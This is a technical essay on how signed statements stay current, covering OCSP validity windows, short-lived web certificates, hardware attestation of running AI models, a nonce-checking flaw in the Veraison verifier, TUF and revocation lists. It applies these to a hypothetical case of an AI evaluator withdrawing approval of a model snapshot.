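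If every client kept its copy of the signed answer until nextUpdate, all the clients using a popular certificate might ask for a new answer at the same moment. The responder can use a web header to tell clients to come back earlier, and it must have a newer answer ready by then. The header is unsigned, so someone on the network could change it. Ito and colleagues tell clients to treat it only as caching guidance and to rely on the times inside the signed answer.

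### What a wrong clock does

A client that relies on the validity window needs an accurate clock, unlike one that uses a nonce. In the March example, the old "good" answer expires at 01:00 on 21 March. A client whose clock is 12 hours slow will accept it until 13:00 that day, which raises the exposure time from 24 hours to 36.

A client whose clock is 12 hours fast will stop accepting the answer at 13:00 on 20 March, which helps in this case. But if the issuer had revoked nothing and had no newer answer, the client would reject a legitimate website's certificate for the last 12 hours of the window.

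A slow clock can also make a client reject the current answer. At 10:00 on 20 March, the slow client's clock shows 22:00 on 19 March. The new "revoked" answer, signed at 01:00 on 20 March, is dated three hours ahead of that clock, so the client must reject it, while still accepting the old "good" answer.

Clock errors therefore limit how short a window can usefully be. If a client's clock is fast by more than the length of the window, the client will reject every answer, even one signed a second ago. For example, a client whose clock is 12 hours fast would reject every eight-hour answer. Ito and colleagues mention allowing a day's tolerance after nextUpdate for poorly synchronised clocks. That would fix this problem, but clients could then accept an eight-hour answer for 32 hours.

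### How long a "good" answer outlives a revocation

Suppose that each answer is valid for a period W and the issuer signs a new one every R, where R is no longer than W, so that there is never a gap. The issuer revokes a certificate at a time t after it signed the newest "good" answer, and signs no more "good" answers after that. For a client with an accurate clock that accepts answers until they expire,

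exposure time = W − t, where 0 ≤ t < R

The exposure is longest, at W, if the revocation comes just after a signing. It approaches its shortest, W − R, if the revocation comes just before the next one. If revocations come at random times, t averages R/2, so

average exposure time = W − R/2

For answers that last 48 hours, the results are:

| Time between signings (R) | Shortest exposure | Average exposure | Longest exposure | Time to repair a failed renewal |
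|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 0 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 0 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |

Signing more often makes the average exposure longer. With daily signing, the newest "good" answer always has at least 24 hours left when the revocation comes, whereas with signing every two days it may be about to expire. But if an issuer waits the full 48 hours and its signing system fails at the moment of renewal, clients that insist on a valid answer will immediately reject every certificate that depended on that renewal. Daily signing gives the engineers a day to repair the system while the previous answers keep working.

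The average exposure can also be written as (W − R) + R/2, where W − R is the repair time. An issuer could sign every hour and make each answer last 25 hours, which would keep the repair time at 24 hours and cut the average exposure from 36 hours to 24.5. Signing even more often would hardly help, because if clients must keep working for a day without new signatures, a revoked certificate can pass as valid for at least a day.

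The formula for the average assumes that revocations come at random times, which may not be true of a small issuer. If an evaluator signs 48-hour answers at 06:00 every day and its staff decide on revocations between 09:00 and 17:00, the newest answer will be about seven hours old at a typical revocation, so the average exposure will be 41 hours instead of 36. Signing in the evening would shorten the exposure.

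### The limits on the web

The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) requires W to be at least eight hours and at most ten days for an OCSP answer about a website's certificate. If W is less than 16 hours, the issuer must provide a new answer before half that time has passed. If W is 16 hours or more, the issuer must provide a new answer at least eight hours before the old one expires and no more than four days after the old one's thisUpdate.

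An issuer that renewed as late as these rules allow would have the following exposure times:

| Validity of each answer | Latest renewal | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| 48 hours | 40 hours | 28 hours | 48 hours |
| 7 days | 4 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| 10 days | 4 days | 8 days | 10 days |

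So under the rules, an issuer could not wait the full 48 hours to renew a 48-hour answer. The rules favour availability, since an issuer of ten-day answers has at least six days to recover from a failed renewal, but a revoked certificate may still be accepted for most of that time.

The exposure time also leaves out the period before the revocation. The issuer has 24 hours to revoke a certificate after obtaining evidence that someone has stolen the key, and up to five days after learning that the certificate contains inaccurate information. If the issuer signed a ten-day "good" answer just before revoking, an inaccurate certificate could keep passing for 15 days after the issuer learned of the error.

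These limits apply only to issuers that offer OCSP, which is optional. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC104* (2026), which passed in September with no votes against, also makes the certificate field that can hold an OCSP address recommended instead of required. Support for nonces is optional too, so a client that uses OCSP on the public web can rely only on the validity window.

### Stapling and Must-Staple

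With OCSP stapling, a website's server has to keep fetching new status answers for its own certificate and pass them on to visitors. Ito and colleagues recommend that both browsers and servers support stapling, so that a browser can check the certificate even when it can't reach the responder. Stapling doesn't change how short the validity window must be, because a stapled answer stays valid as long as any other copy.

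Ordinary stapling is optional, so a browser can't conclude much from a missing answer. The server may not support stapling, or an attacker using a stolen key may have left the answer out because it would show that the certificate was revoked. Most browsers continue the connection in either case.

In 2013 the CA/Browser Forum discussed a way to tell these cases apart. The draft in its *Ballot 103* would have let a certificate state that its website supported stapling. The later Must-Staple mark required a browser that recognised it to refuse the connection unless the server supplied a valid status answer. The mark was part of the signed certificate, so an attacker couldn't remove it. In a browser that obeyed the mark, a revoked certificate would stop working once the last "good" answer expired, even if the attacker blocked every query to the responder.

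Few websites used Must-Staple, largely because the owner took on a new risk for a benefit that reached only some visitors. Firefox enforced it but Chrome didn't, so a thief with a stolen key could still deceive most people. If the website's server failed to fetch a new OCSP answer in time, Firefox would lock users out even though the site's certificate was good. Popular server software often handled stapling badly, which made this more likely, and even a well-run server could do nothing if the issuer's responder was down for longer than the stored answer lasted. Let's Encrypt then closed its OCSP service, which left its customers with no answer to staple.

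### From short-lived answers to short-lived certificates

A certificate with Must-Staple and seven-day answers behaves much like a certificate that expires after seven days, because either way the website needs a new signature from its issuer every week or it loses visitors. But a seven-day certificate needs one signed document instead of two, and browsers that ignored Must-Staple do enforce expiry dates.

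An early proposal from the CA/Browser Forum (2015) would have treated certificates valid for less than 96 hours separately. At the time, issuers had to update their OCSP information at least every four days (96 hours), so such a certificate would expire before an update was due. The proposal allowed the validity period to start up to 24 hours before the certificate was issued, so a browser whose clock was almost a day slow could have accepted a new certificate immediately.

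The CA/Browser Forum adopted a rule for short-lived certificates in 2023, in the same ballot that made OCSP optional. The rule limited their validity to ten days, with a later reduction to seven. An issuer may revoke a short-lived certificate but can let it expire instead, even if someone has stolen the key.

Let's Encrypt made such certificates available to everyone in January 2026. They are valid for 160 hours, or six days and 16 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Website owners have to ask for them, and Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default. The short lifetime is compulsory only for certificates that name an IP address instead of a domain, because IP addresses change hands more often.

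The exposure formula also applies here if we measure time from the theft of the key and the thief can use the current certificate until it expires. In *Let’s Encrypt’s Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, Ristić (2026) expects websites to renew six-day certificates after about four days. A stolen key would then be useful for at most 160 hours, and for about 112 hours (just under five days) on average. For a 90-day certificate renewed every 60 days, the maximum is 90 days and the average is 60, assuming that revocation has no effect.

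Whether short-lived certificates are an improvement depends on that assumption. If the issuer learned of the theft within hours and every browser checked the issuer's 48-hour revocation answers, revocation would stop the thief sooner than expiry. Ristić thinks revoking a stolen certificate is pointless because "no one will notice". McPherrin also calls revocation unreliable and says many relying parties remain vulnerable until the certificate expires. The Baseline Requirements oblige issuers to revoke certificates, but only advise relying parties to check for revocation.

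### The 47-day limit

The lifetimes of ordinary certificates are also getting shorter. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. A 47-day certificate still does not count as short-lived, so issuers will have to revoke it when something goes wrong. Let’s Encrypt will reduce its own maximum from 90 days to 45 by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

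The schedule passed in April 2025 with votes from 25 certificate issuers and from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five issuers abstained and nobody voted against. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate describes the facts when it is issued and becomes more likely to be wrong as time passes. For instance, a domain may change owners while the old owner still holds a valid certificate for it. Revocation helps only if someone notices the problem, the issuer acts and the browser checks, whereas a certificate expires without anyone acting. The ballot calls the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

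This argument is strong for the web, where browsers already refuse expired certificates. It is weaker for a new kind of certificate, because someone first has to write software that checks the expiry date and refuses to continue once that date has passed.

### When renewal fails

The main objection to short lifetimes is that they make a website depend on frequent renewals. Ristić considers a server that tries to renew its certificate once a day. If it starts 30 days before the certificate expires, it has about 30 chances to succeed. With a six-day certificate it has about three, so a fault on Friday evening may take the website down before anyone returns to work on Monday. Ristić concludes that the owner needs staff on weekend shifts, though not on call around the clock.

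Short-lived certificates may also fail for visitors whose clocks are wrong. Ristić once worried about this but has heard no complaints for a couple of years and isn't sure the problem still exists.

The CA/Browser Forum's ballot partly answers the worry about renewals. Issuers have always had to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, so website owners should already be able to replace one within a day. An owner who can't renew every four days would also struggle to replace a certificate after its key was stolen. The ballot acknowledges, however, that many owners have never worked this way. It lowers the limit in stages partly because nobody could predict all the consequences.

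Relying on renewals still seems safer than requiring a live answer for every connection. The server can keep trying to renew for more than two days before a six-day certificate expires, and visitors notice nothing in the meantime. Let's Encrypt's 17-hour failure in May 2017 also blocked requests for new certificates, but a website with 64 hours left on its certificate would have had time to renew afterwards, while one with a one-day certificate might not have. Google Trust Services, Google's certificate authority, offers one-day certificates, but Ristić advises readers not to use one merely because they can.

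### A new signature on an old check

A new certificate doesn't always mean a new check. Before issuing a certificate, an authority verifies that the applicant controls the domain, but it may reuse the result for later certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* therefore limits the age of the check separately from the lifetime of the certificate. Adding the two limits gives the greatest possible age of the check on the certificate's last day:

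| From | Maximum certificate lifetime | Maximum age of domain check at issue | Maximum age of check at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

If the Forum shortened only certificate lifetimes, a 47-day certificate issued in 2029 could still rely on a domain check from 200 days before its issue. Some certificates also name the organisation behind the website, and an issuer may reuse its check of that organisation's details for 398 days. In 2029, the organisation's name on an unexpired 47-day certificate could therefore rely on a check up to 445 days old.

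Website owners can repeat domain checks often because software does the work. An AI evaluation may be much harder to repeat. A multiple-choice test can be rerun automatically, but an evaluation in which specialists spend weeks trying to get dangerous advice from a model can't be repeated weekly. The evaluator may also need the developer's permission and special access to the model. Signing the same result again, however, takes almost no effort.

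In the September case, the evaluator could have replaced its four-month approval with seven-day approvals, signed every Tuesday from 1 September. The approval signed on 8 September would have expired on the 15th, five days after the withdrawal instead of 112. The evaluator would have needed only 18 signatures to cover the rest of the year. If the evaluator had closed down or forgotten about snapshot A, the approval would have lapsed by itself.

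But if a script signs the approvals, it probably checks only whether someone at the evaluator has recorded a withdrawal. It doesn't retest snapshot A or look for new evidence about the old test. Without a withdrawal, the approval signed on 15 December would have relied on an evaluation that was 105 days old, and a customer could easily have mistaken the signing date for the date of the last test.

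With weekly signing, the customer would still have learned within days that the evaluator had changed its mind, but the evaluator would not have found a reason to do so any sooner. If each renewal required a new evaluation and each evaluation took three weeks, a seven-day window would be possible only if the evaluator ran several evaluations at once. Even then, each approval would rest on tests that began at least three weeks earlier.

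## Can a nonce show which model is running now?

With weekly approvals, the customer in the September case would learn about a withdrawal, but not whether the company's servers were running snapshot A or something else. Hardware attestation can provide evidence about the servers, and a nonce can show that the hardware signed this evidence today. How much the evidence proves depends on what the hardware measured and what the customer's software checks.

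### How a chip reports what it loaded

A server can run a model inside a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software that goes into it. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, gives the rule for a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps such hashes in registers:

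new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Software can extend a register this way but can't overwrite it, so the final value reflects every component and the order in which they loaded.

When someone requests a report, the chip signs a hash of the register values together with a short piece of data from the requester, such as a nonce. The signing key stays inside the chip, and the hardware manufacturer or, in Amazon's system, the cloud provider certifies it, so the company that rents the server can't forge a report.

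Identifying the model's weights may take a further step. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the weights take up too much memory to go into the software image that the hardware measures at the start, so the developer sends them in later. The measured program then hashes them and puts the hash in the report. The hardware measures only the program, so identifying the weights depends on the program hashing them correctly. Without this hash, the report would look the same for snapshot A and snapshot B.

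The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published in 2023 as RFC 9334, names the parties. The attester is the machine that produces the report. The verifier compares the report with reference values, which are the measurements of approved software, and issues a verdict. The relying party acts on the verdict. In the September case, the company's server would be the attester and the customer the relying party. The reference values would include the hash of snapshot A.

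### Three ways to date a report

An old report still has a valid signature and the right measurements, so the verifier needs a way to tell when the attester made it. The IETF architecture describes three ways to do this, using timestamps, nonces or epoch identifiers.

With a timestamp, the attester signs the time into the report, and the verifier accepts the report if

time of check − time of report < threshold

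This works like a validity window whose length the verifier chooses. The two clocks have to agree fairly closely, and the threshold has to allow for any difference. Many enclaves also have no clock of their own and would have to take the time from the surrounding machine, which they are supposed to treat as untrustworthy.

A nonce avoids the clock problem, as it does in OCSP, by showing that the attester signed the report after the verifier generated the nonce. But the measurements inside may be much older than the signature. If the server measured its software when it started on 1 September, a report signed on 12 September will contain 11-day-old measurements. A verifier that trusts the attester to state their age correctly can allow for this by checking that

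(time of check − time nonce sent) + (time of report − time of measurement) < threshold

Each bracket uses only one machine's clock, so the clocks don't need to agree. If the exchange takes one second, the total here is 11 days and one second. The old measurement may still be accurate, because the server may not have changed since it started. But if the measured program can load new weights without recording them, a fresh signature on that measurement won't reveal the change.

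Epoch identifiers are values that a distributor sends to both the attester and the verifier at regular intervals. The attester puts the latest one in its report, and the verifier checks that it is recent. Many machines can use the same identifier, so the verifier doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each request. If the distributor sends a new identifier every ten minutes and the verifier accepts the latest two, to allow for slow delivery, a report can pass for up to 20 minutes. But someone who delays the identifiers on their way to the verifier can make it accept old reports as fresh. Authenticating the identifiers stops an attacker from forging them but doesn't prevent this delay.

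With any of these methods, the server could change immediately after signing. The IETF therefore treats freshness as the maximum age the checking party will accept.

### Passports and background checks

The architecture also describes two routes for the report. In the passport model, the attester sends its report to the verifier, receives a signed verdict and shows that verdict to relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport at several borders. In the background-check model, the attester sends its report to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, like an employer who contacts an applicant's former employers.

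The passport model resembles OCSP stapling. The party being checked carries the proof, many relying parties can use the same copy, and the verifier doesn't have to be online when they check it, but the verdict gets older while the attester carries it. A background check can produce a new verdict each time, but the relying party must either reach the verifier or run one itself.

A relying party can use its own nonce with a passport, but the verifier signed the passport before that nonce existed, so the attester has to sign the nonce separately, along with the time since it made its original report. If the attester made its report four minutes before sending the passport, and the relying party acts two seconds after sending its nonce, the relying party should treat the evidence as four minutes and two seconds old.

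*Remote Attestation*, the AI company Cohere's documentation for its Model Vault Encrypted service, describes a deployed system that uses both models. On servers with AMD processors, a program in the customer's environment makes a background check. It sends a new nonce whenever it fetches the server's encryption key, then checks the report itself, with help from an NVIDIA service for the graphics processors (GPUs). On servers with Intel processors, Intel's verification service checks the report and signs a token valid for a few minutes. If a token lasted five minutes, a server that changed just after receiving one could still pass checks until the token expired, whereas a presigned OCSP answer on the public web may last ten days.

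In both cases the report covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the software that runs the model, the rules for its containers, and the GPU's firmware and drivers. Cohere publishes the approved values as signed releases, and customers can check them by rebuilding the software from public source code. The documentation doesn't list the weights separately, so a customer who wanted proof that snapshot A was running would need to know whether the measured software accepts only that snapshot's weights.

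A matching nonce also doesn't prove that the machine that signed the report is the one answering questions. Someone in between could forward the nonce to an approved server and send the customer's data elsewhere. Cohere deals with this by having each enclave generate an encryption key pair and include the public key in its report. The customer's software encrypts requests with that public key, so only an attested enclave can read them.

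### Linking an answer to an audit

Cohere's reports identify software but don't connect it to a test result. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to make that connection when the developer won't reveal the weights, the auditor won't reveal the test questions, and neither trusts the cloud company that runs the machines. Their design has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** An enclave receives the developer's encrypted model and makes a smaller version by storing the weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. It signs a record linking the hashes of the two versions. This step is optional.
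2. **Audit.** A new enclave receives the model from the developer and the test from the auditor, both encrypted. It runs the test, signs a record linking the result to the hashes of the model, test code and test data, and publishes the record in a public log.
3. **Use.** Another enclave downloads the audit record and includes it in its own first report. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the record. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed record that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

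If the company in the September case used this system, a customer who asked about a refund could check the signed record against the public log to confirm that the model with the September score gave the answer. The customer could also show a regulator the record as evidence that an audited model had given a bad answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use after a self-driving car accident, when the operator might have to prove in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

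The design has six security goals. Users must be able to verify the model's weights and code, the version of the audit, and the source of each answer. The weights and test data must stay secret. The enclave software and all the hashes must be public. Each session must start with empty memory so that one user's prompts can't leak to another. The threat model includes network attackers and people with physical or administrative control of the host, but excludes attempts to shut the service down. None of the goals concerns whether the audit is still in force.

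The prototype ran its compressed Llama 3.1 model in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarisation and toxic conversation. They compared it with two ordinary CPU set-ups and a GPU:

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
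|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary CPU cores. The paper says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that ratio matches the price of the four ordinary cores. At the listed prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and ran at less than a hundredth of its speed. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times. Cohere's service already uses such GPUs, so the prototype's cost is a poor guide to what attestation has to cost now.

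The preparation step is meant to let a developer deploy the full model while using the smaller version's audit as an approximation. The signed record proves that the smaller version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In a separate comparison, versions with 4-bit and 8-bit weights had similar results, scoring 56.2% and 57.5% on MMLU, counting only valid answers, and producing 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500. However, the uncompressed model in the table scored 7.5 points higher than the one in the enclave, partly because it had a different context size. A developer near a pass mark could therefore pass or fail depending on which version the auditor tested.

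Users also have to trust the hardware maker. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, including interfering with their memory. An auditor could repeat the audit on different makers' hardware and let users choose which maker to trust, but then a single broken enclave could leak the weights or the test questions.

The published protocols omit replay prevention. Unless it is added, a signed record for one prompt will still match if someone sends the same prompt a month later, though it will not match a different prompt. This matters most to a regulator or anyone else who sees the record but took no part in the encrypted exchange.

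There is also no procedure for withdrawing an audit. Because the hardware's report covers the enclave's own software, users can stop trusting a software version that turns out to have a security flaw. But if the auditor lost confidence in the September result, the old record would stay in the log and snapshot A's hash would still match it. Every answer would still come with new proof that the model had obtained that result. The proof would be historically accurate, but a customer could easily mistake it for a current endorsement.

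### A nonce that nobody compared

Project Veraison is an open-source verifier built on the IETF architecture. In June 2026 Sokolov used it to check records of AI agents' actions. For each test, Sokolov added the hash of an action's recorded outcome to a register in a simulated TPM, then submitted the signed report. Veraison returned "affirming" for a genuine report and "contraindicated" when the outcome differed from the approved one or when Sokolov changed a single byte of the report.

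Sokolov's earlier, simpler checker had also rejected old reports, but Veraison's TPM code accepted them. Veraison generated a nonce for every session, and the chip included it in its signed report. Veraison's code then checked the signature and the measurements but not the nonce, so an old report passed because its signature was still valid and its measurements still matched.

The verdict made this harder to notice because it included the current session's nonce, which Veraison had copied from its own session record, not from the chip's report. A relying party that saw the expected nonce in a signed verdict could reasonably have assumed that Veraison had checked it against the chip's report.

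Sokolov then read the code for four other kinds of report. The other TPM scheme also failed to compare the nonce, while the three schemes for Arm and AMD hardware did compare it. Veraison's framework supplied the nonce but left each scheme to do the comparison.

The published correction adds a line that makes the nonce in the signed report available to Veraison's policy rules. It also adds a rule that compares this nonce with the session's and changes the verdict to "contraindicated" if they differ. The rule first converts one of the nonces, because the two arrive in slightly different text encodings and could look different even when they match. With both changes installed, Sokolov submitted the same report in two sessions. Veraison accepted it in the session for which the chip had made it and rejected it in the other.

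Sokolov told Veraison's maintainers about the flaw on 28 June. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change with the first part and tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The change did not include the comparison rule, so anyone relying on it would still need a policy that makes the comparison.

Only one scheme went through the full test, and the TPM was simulated. Neither limitation weakens the main finding, because the comparison was missing from the verifier's code, which would also have accepted an old report from a real chip. But Veraison is reference code, and Sokolov doesn't claim that any production service relied on the faulty scheme.

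The same mistake could easily go unnoticed elsewhere. A nonce protects the relying party only if some program compares the value in the signed report with the one the relying party sent. Tests that use only fresh reports can't detect a missing comparison, because correct and faulty verifiers both accept them.

### Nonces in proofs for single answers

Three other designs attach a signed record to an individual AI answer, as Attestable Audits does, but they treat nonces differently. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an addition to existing AI APIs. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an unfinished IETF draft, defines a receipt that an enclave signs after each answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to provide evidence that a particular safety filter ran.

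| Design | Nonce | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AEX | Optional; the client supplies it | None about the weights |
| AIR | Optional; a checker who supplies one must compare it | A hash of the model's files, stated by the enclave's program |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | None; each input gets a new hardware report | None; the hardware measures the filter, not the agent |

In AEX, the signed hash of the request includes the client's nonce. Guan expects this to help detect replay if the client also limits the age of records or keeps track of earlier ones. The nonce also protects privacy, because without it someone who saw the hash of a short request could work out the request by hashing likely guesses. Clients can require a signed record, and a service that can't provide one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. OCSP clients have no such way to insist on a nonce. But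 the AI provider itself may sign the record, and then the customer still has to trust the provider.

AIR states the rule that Veraison's TPM code had missed. A checker who doesn't send a nonce can instead keep a list of receipt identifiers and reject any that appear twice. A checker must use at least one of these methods to treat a receipt as proof that an enclave produced the answer. Tsyrulnikov points out that even then, a nonce proves freshness only to the party that issued it. An auditor who reads the receipt a year later has no independent evidence of when the enclave signed it, because the enclave's program supplies the time. The receipt also refers to a hardware report that usually dates from when the server started.

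Proof-of-Guardrail includes both the prompt and the answer in each hardware report, so an old report normally won't match a new conversation. But the version for chat agents leaves out the prompt, so a proof for the answer "Yes, that is safe" would also match the same answer to a different question. Jin and colleagues simulated changes to the filter's code, the report and the answer, and their checker detected all of them. They didn't test whether it would detect an old proof.

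Their proof also provides little information about the model. The developer loads the private agent after the hardware has measured the filter, and in the experiments the model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers. Running a filter also doesn't guarantee that an answer is safe. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer could look for ways around it because its code is public. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

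Adding such a proof doesn't have to slow an answer down much. The enclave made answers take 25% to 38% longer to generate, and producing the report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical one that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the enclave needed more memory.

### A fresh report checked against an old list

Under the IETF's definition of freshness, a verdict should reflect the latest reference values and verifier policy as well as the server's latest report. A nonce sent to the server can't establish this, because the server doesn't control which reference values the verifier uses.

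Suppose that the evaluator signs a list of approved models on 1 September and removes snapshot A from it on 10 September, but the customer's software doesn't fetch the new version. On 12 September the software sends a nonce to the company's server. A second later it receives a report with the right nonce and the hash of snapshot A. It finds the hash in the old list and starts work. With the new list, it would have rejected the same report.

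Cohere's Intel tokens identify the policy that Intel's service applied and include its hash, so a customer can tell which list the verifier used, but not whether a newer one exists. A faster exchange with the server won't keep the list current, because updating it is a separate task.

A fresh report also cannot make up for a bad evaluation. An enclave will run a test with a grading error and sign the result, just as it would with a sound test. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues designed, the signed hashes in each audit record identify the exact test code and data, so once someone finds the error, an auditor could search the public log for every result it affected. The auditor would then need a way to tell the people relying on those results.

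## Can a lasting certificate be paired with a short-lived status?

An auditor can warn people about a grading error without re-signing every old certificate. Several published designs leave the lasting record unchanged and put whatever may change in a small companion file, which the issuer re-signs every few hours or days. A presigned OCSP response is a companion file for one certificate. Software updaters, browsers and digital credential systems use a single file to cover thousands or millions of records.

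### The Update Framework

An old release of a program still carries its developer's genuine signature after someone finds a security hole in it. An attacker who can get a computer to install the old release, or to miss the new one, can then exploit the hole. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for preventing this. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. It divides the signing among four files:

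- **root** lists the keys that may sign the other files.
- **targets** lists the hash and size of each file on offer.
- **snapshot** is an index of the current version numbers of the targets files, and is unrelated to model snapshots.
- **timestamp** gives the version number of the latest index and usually its hash.

Each of TUF's four metadata files has its own version number and expiry date. An automated process re-signs the timestamp file frequently, while the others can last much longer, so only the timestamp key has to be on a connected machine and the other keys can stay offline. TUF's designers consider the risk minimal if the timestamp key is stolen. The thief could keep putting new dates on an old index until the index itself expired, but couldn't add a malicious program to the targets file. Someone who steals an OCSP responder's key can do more harm, because that key signs the status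 itself.

### Freezes and rollbacks

In a freeze attack, someone keeps giving the client the same outdated files, so that it never learns of newer ones. In a rollback attack, someone gives it files older than those it has already seen. A TUF client guards against both as follows:

1. It notes the time at which the update starts.
2. It downloads any newer root files, one version at a time. Enough of the previous root's keys and of the new root's keys must have signed each one.
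3. It downloads the timestamp file, verifies the signature and compares the version number with the one it has stored. A lower number suggests a rollback, and an equal number means that nothing has changed.
4. It rejects a new timestamp file that has expired, and reports a possible freeze.
5. It downloads the index and checks that it matches the timestamp file, that none of the version numbers in it has gone down, and that it hasn't expired.
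6. It checks the targets file in a similar way, and then the program itself.

Expiry dates limit how long a freeze can last. Version numbers stop a rollback even if the older file hasn't expired, but only for a client that has seen a newer file. A newly installed client has no stored version number to compare against, so only the expiry date protects it.

Version numbers also make a new attack possible. Someone who briefly controls the signing keys could publish version 1,000,000, and clients would then reject the genuine version 43 as too old. To recover, the owner replaces the timestamp and index keys through a new root file, which makes clients delete their stored timestamp and index files.

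Each project using TUF has to choose its own expiry periods, and the application has to decide what to do when an update fails. OCSP clients face the same choice between soft fail and hard fail. TUF also depends on the client's clock, and its specification lists as an open question whether to add a mode for the many users whose clocks seem to be wrong.

*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, describes this regular re-signing as "by far the most controversial part of TUF", aimed at a "pretty narrow" threat. This complaint is reasonable for software updates, where other checks already keep out files the developer never signed. But for approvals that an evaluator may withdraw, a genuine but outdated file is the main problem.

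Suppose that in the September case the evaluator lists its approvals in a targets file and signs a new timestamp file at 06:00 every day, valid for 48 hours. It never has to re-sign the September test result. At 09:00 on 10 September it publishes a second version of the list that omits snapshot A. The last timestamp file for the first version expires at 06:00 on 12 September. If the company shows a new customer the old files at noon that day, the customer's software will reject them. If an existing customer's software has already received the second version, it will reject the first even before the timestamp expires.

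### Lists of revoked certificates

A client that downloads an issuer's revocation list, the older alternative to OCSP, can check many certificates without revealing which ones. On the web, though, these lists are large. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) counts about 3,000 active lists from the certificate authorities Mozilla trusts. They total 300 MB, and a browser would have to keep downloading them to stay current.

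Mozilla's solution, CRLite, is a compressed version of all these lists. It covers every revoked certificate that appears in the Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that authorities issue. Firefox downloads a 4 MB file every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours, for an average of 300 kB a day. It looks up certificates on the user's computer, so not even Mozilla learns which sites someone visits.

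The compression relies on filters, which are compact tests of whether an item belongs to a set. A filter flags every revoked certificate but also some good ones by mistake. CRLite corrects these mistakes with a second filter, which is possible because the public logs list in advance the certificates a browser might encounter.

Chrome instead sends its users a hand-picked selection of revocations. A recent selection took up 600 kB but covered only about 35,000 of the four million revocations, or roughly 1%. The dangerous ones are hard to identify and therefore hard to prioritize. Mozilla found that about half of all revocations have no stated reason, and that the reasons issuers do give are often a poor guide to the risk.

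Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137. As its share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 milliseconds to 39.9. Web revocation therefore now works for these users, contrary to the common complaint, but no other browser had an equivalent in 2025. If a revocation just misses an update, the next one may still be 12 hours away, on top of the time that the issuer and Mozilla take to publish the revocation.

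An evaluator would probably not need this much compression. If it had issued 300 approvals and revoked them all, a list with a 16-byte identifier for each would be under 5 kB before the signature. On 10 September the evaluator would add snapshot A's approval to the list, and any customer who downloaded the new version would see the withdrawal. CRLite's method would be more useful to a customer whose software had to follow thousands of evaluators.

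### One bit for each credential

*Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for digital credentials, gives each credential a position in a long string of bits. The credential contains this position and the address of the list, and neither changes during the credential's life. To revoke the credential, the issuer changes the bit at that position from 0 to 1 and signs the list again. The relying party downloads the list, verifies the signature, checks that the list is for revocations, decompresses it and reads the bit.

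A list must have room for at least 131,072 credentials, which takes 16 KB before compression. If the issuer has revoked only a handful, the list is almost all zeros and compresses to a few hundred bytes.

Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, describe a similar design for several other credential formats, including one for driving licences on phones. The IETF approved it in June 2026. They compare the size of a compressed status list with that of a compressed list of revoked identifiers, leaving out signatures and other additions:

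| Credentials | Share revoked | Status list | List of revoked identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 1.4 KB | 15.4 KB |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 442 bytes | 1.6 KB |
| 1 million | 1% | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
| 1 million | 50% | 122.1 KB | 7.6 MB |
| 100 million | 1% | 1.3 MB | 15.3 MB |

A million status bits take up 122 KB uncompressed. Compression works well when revocations are rare, but does nothing when half the credentials are revoked at random.

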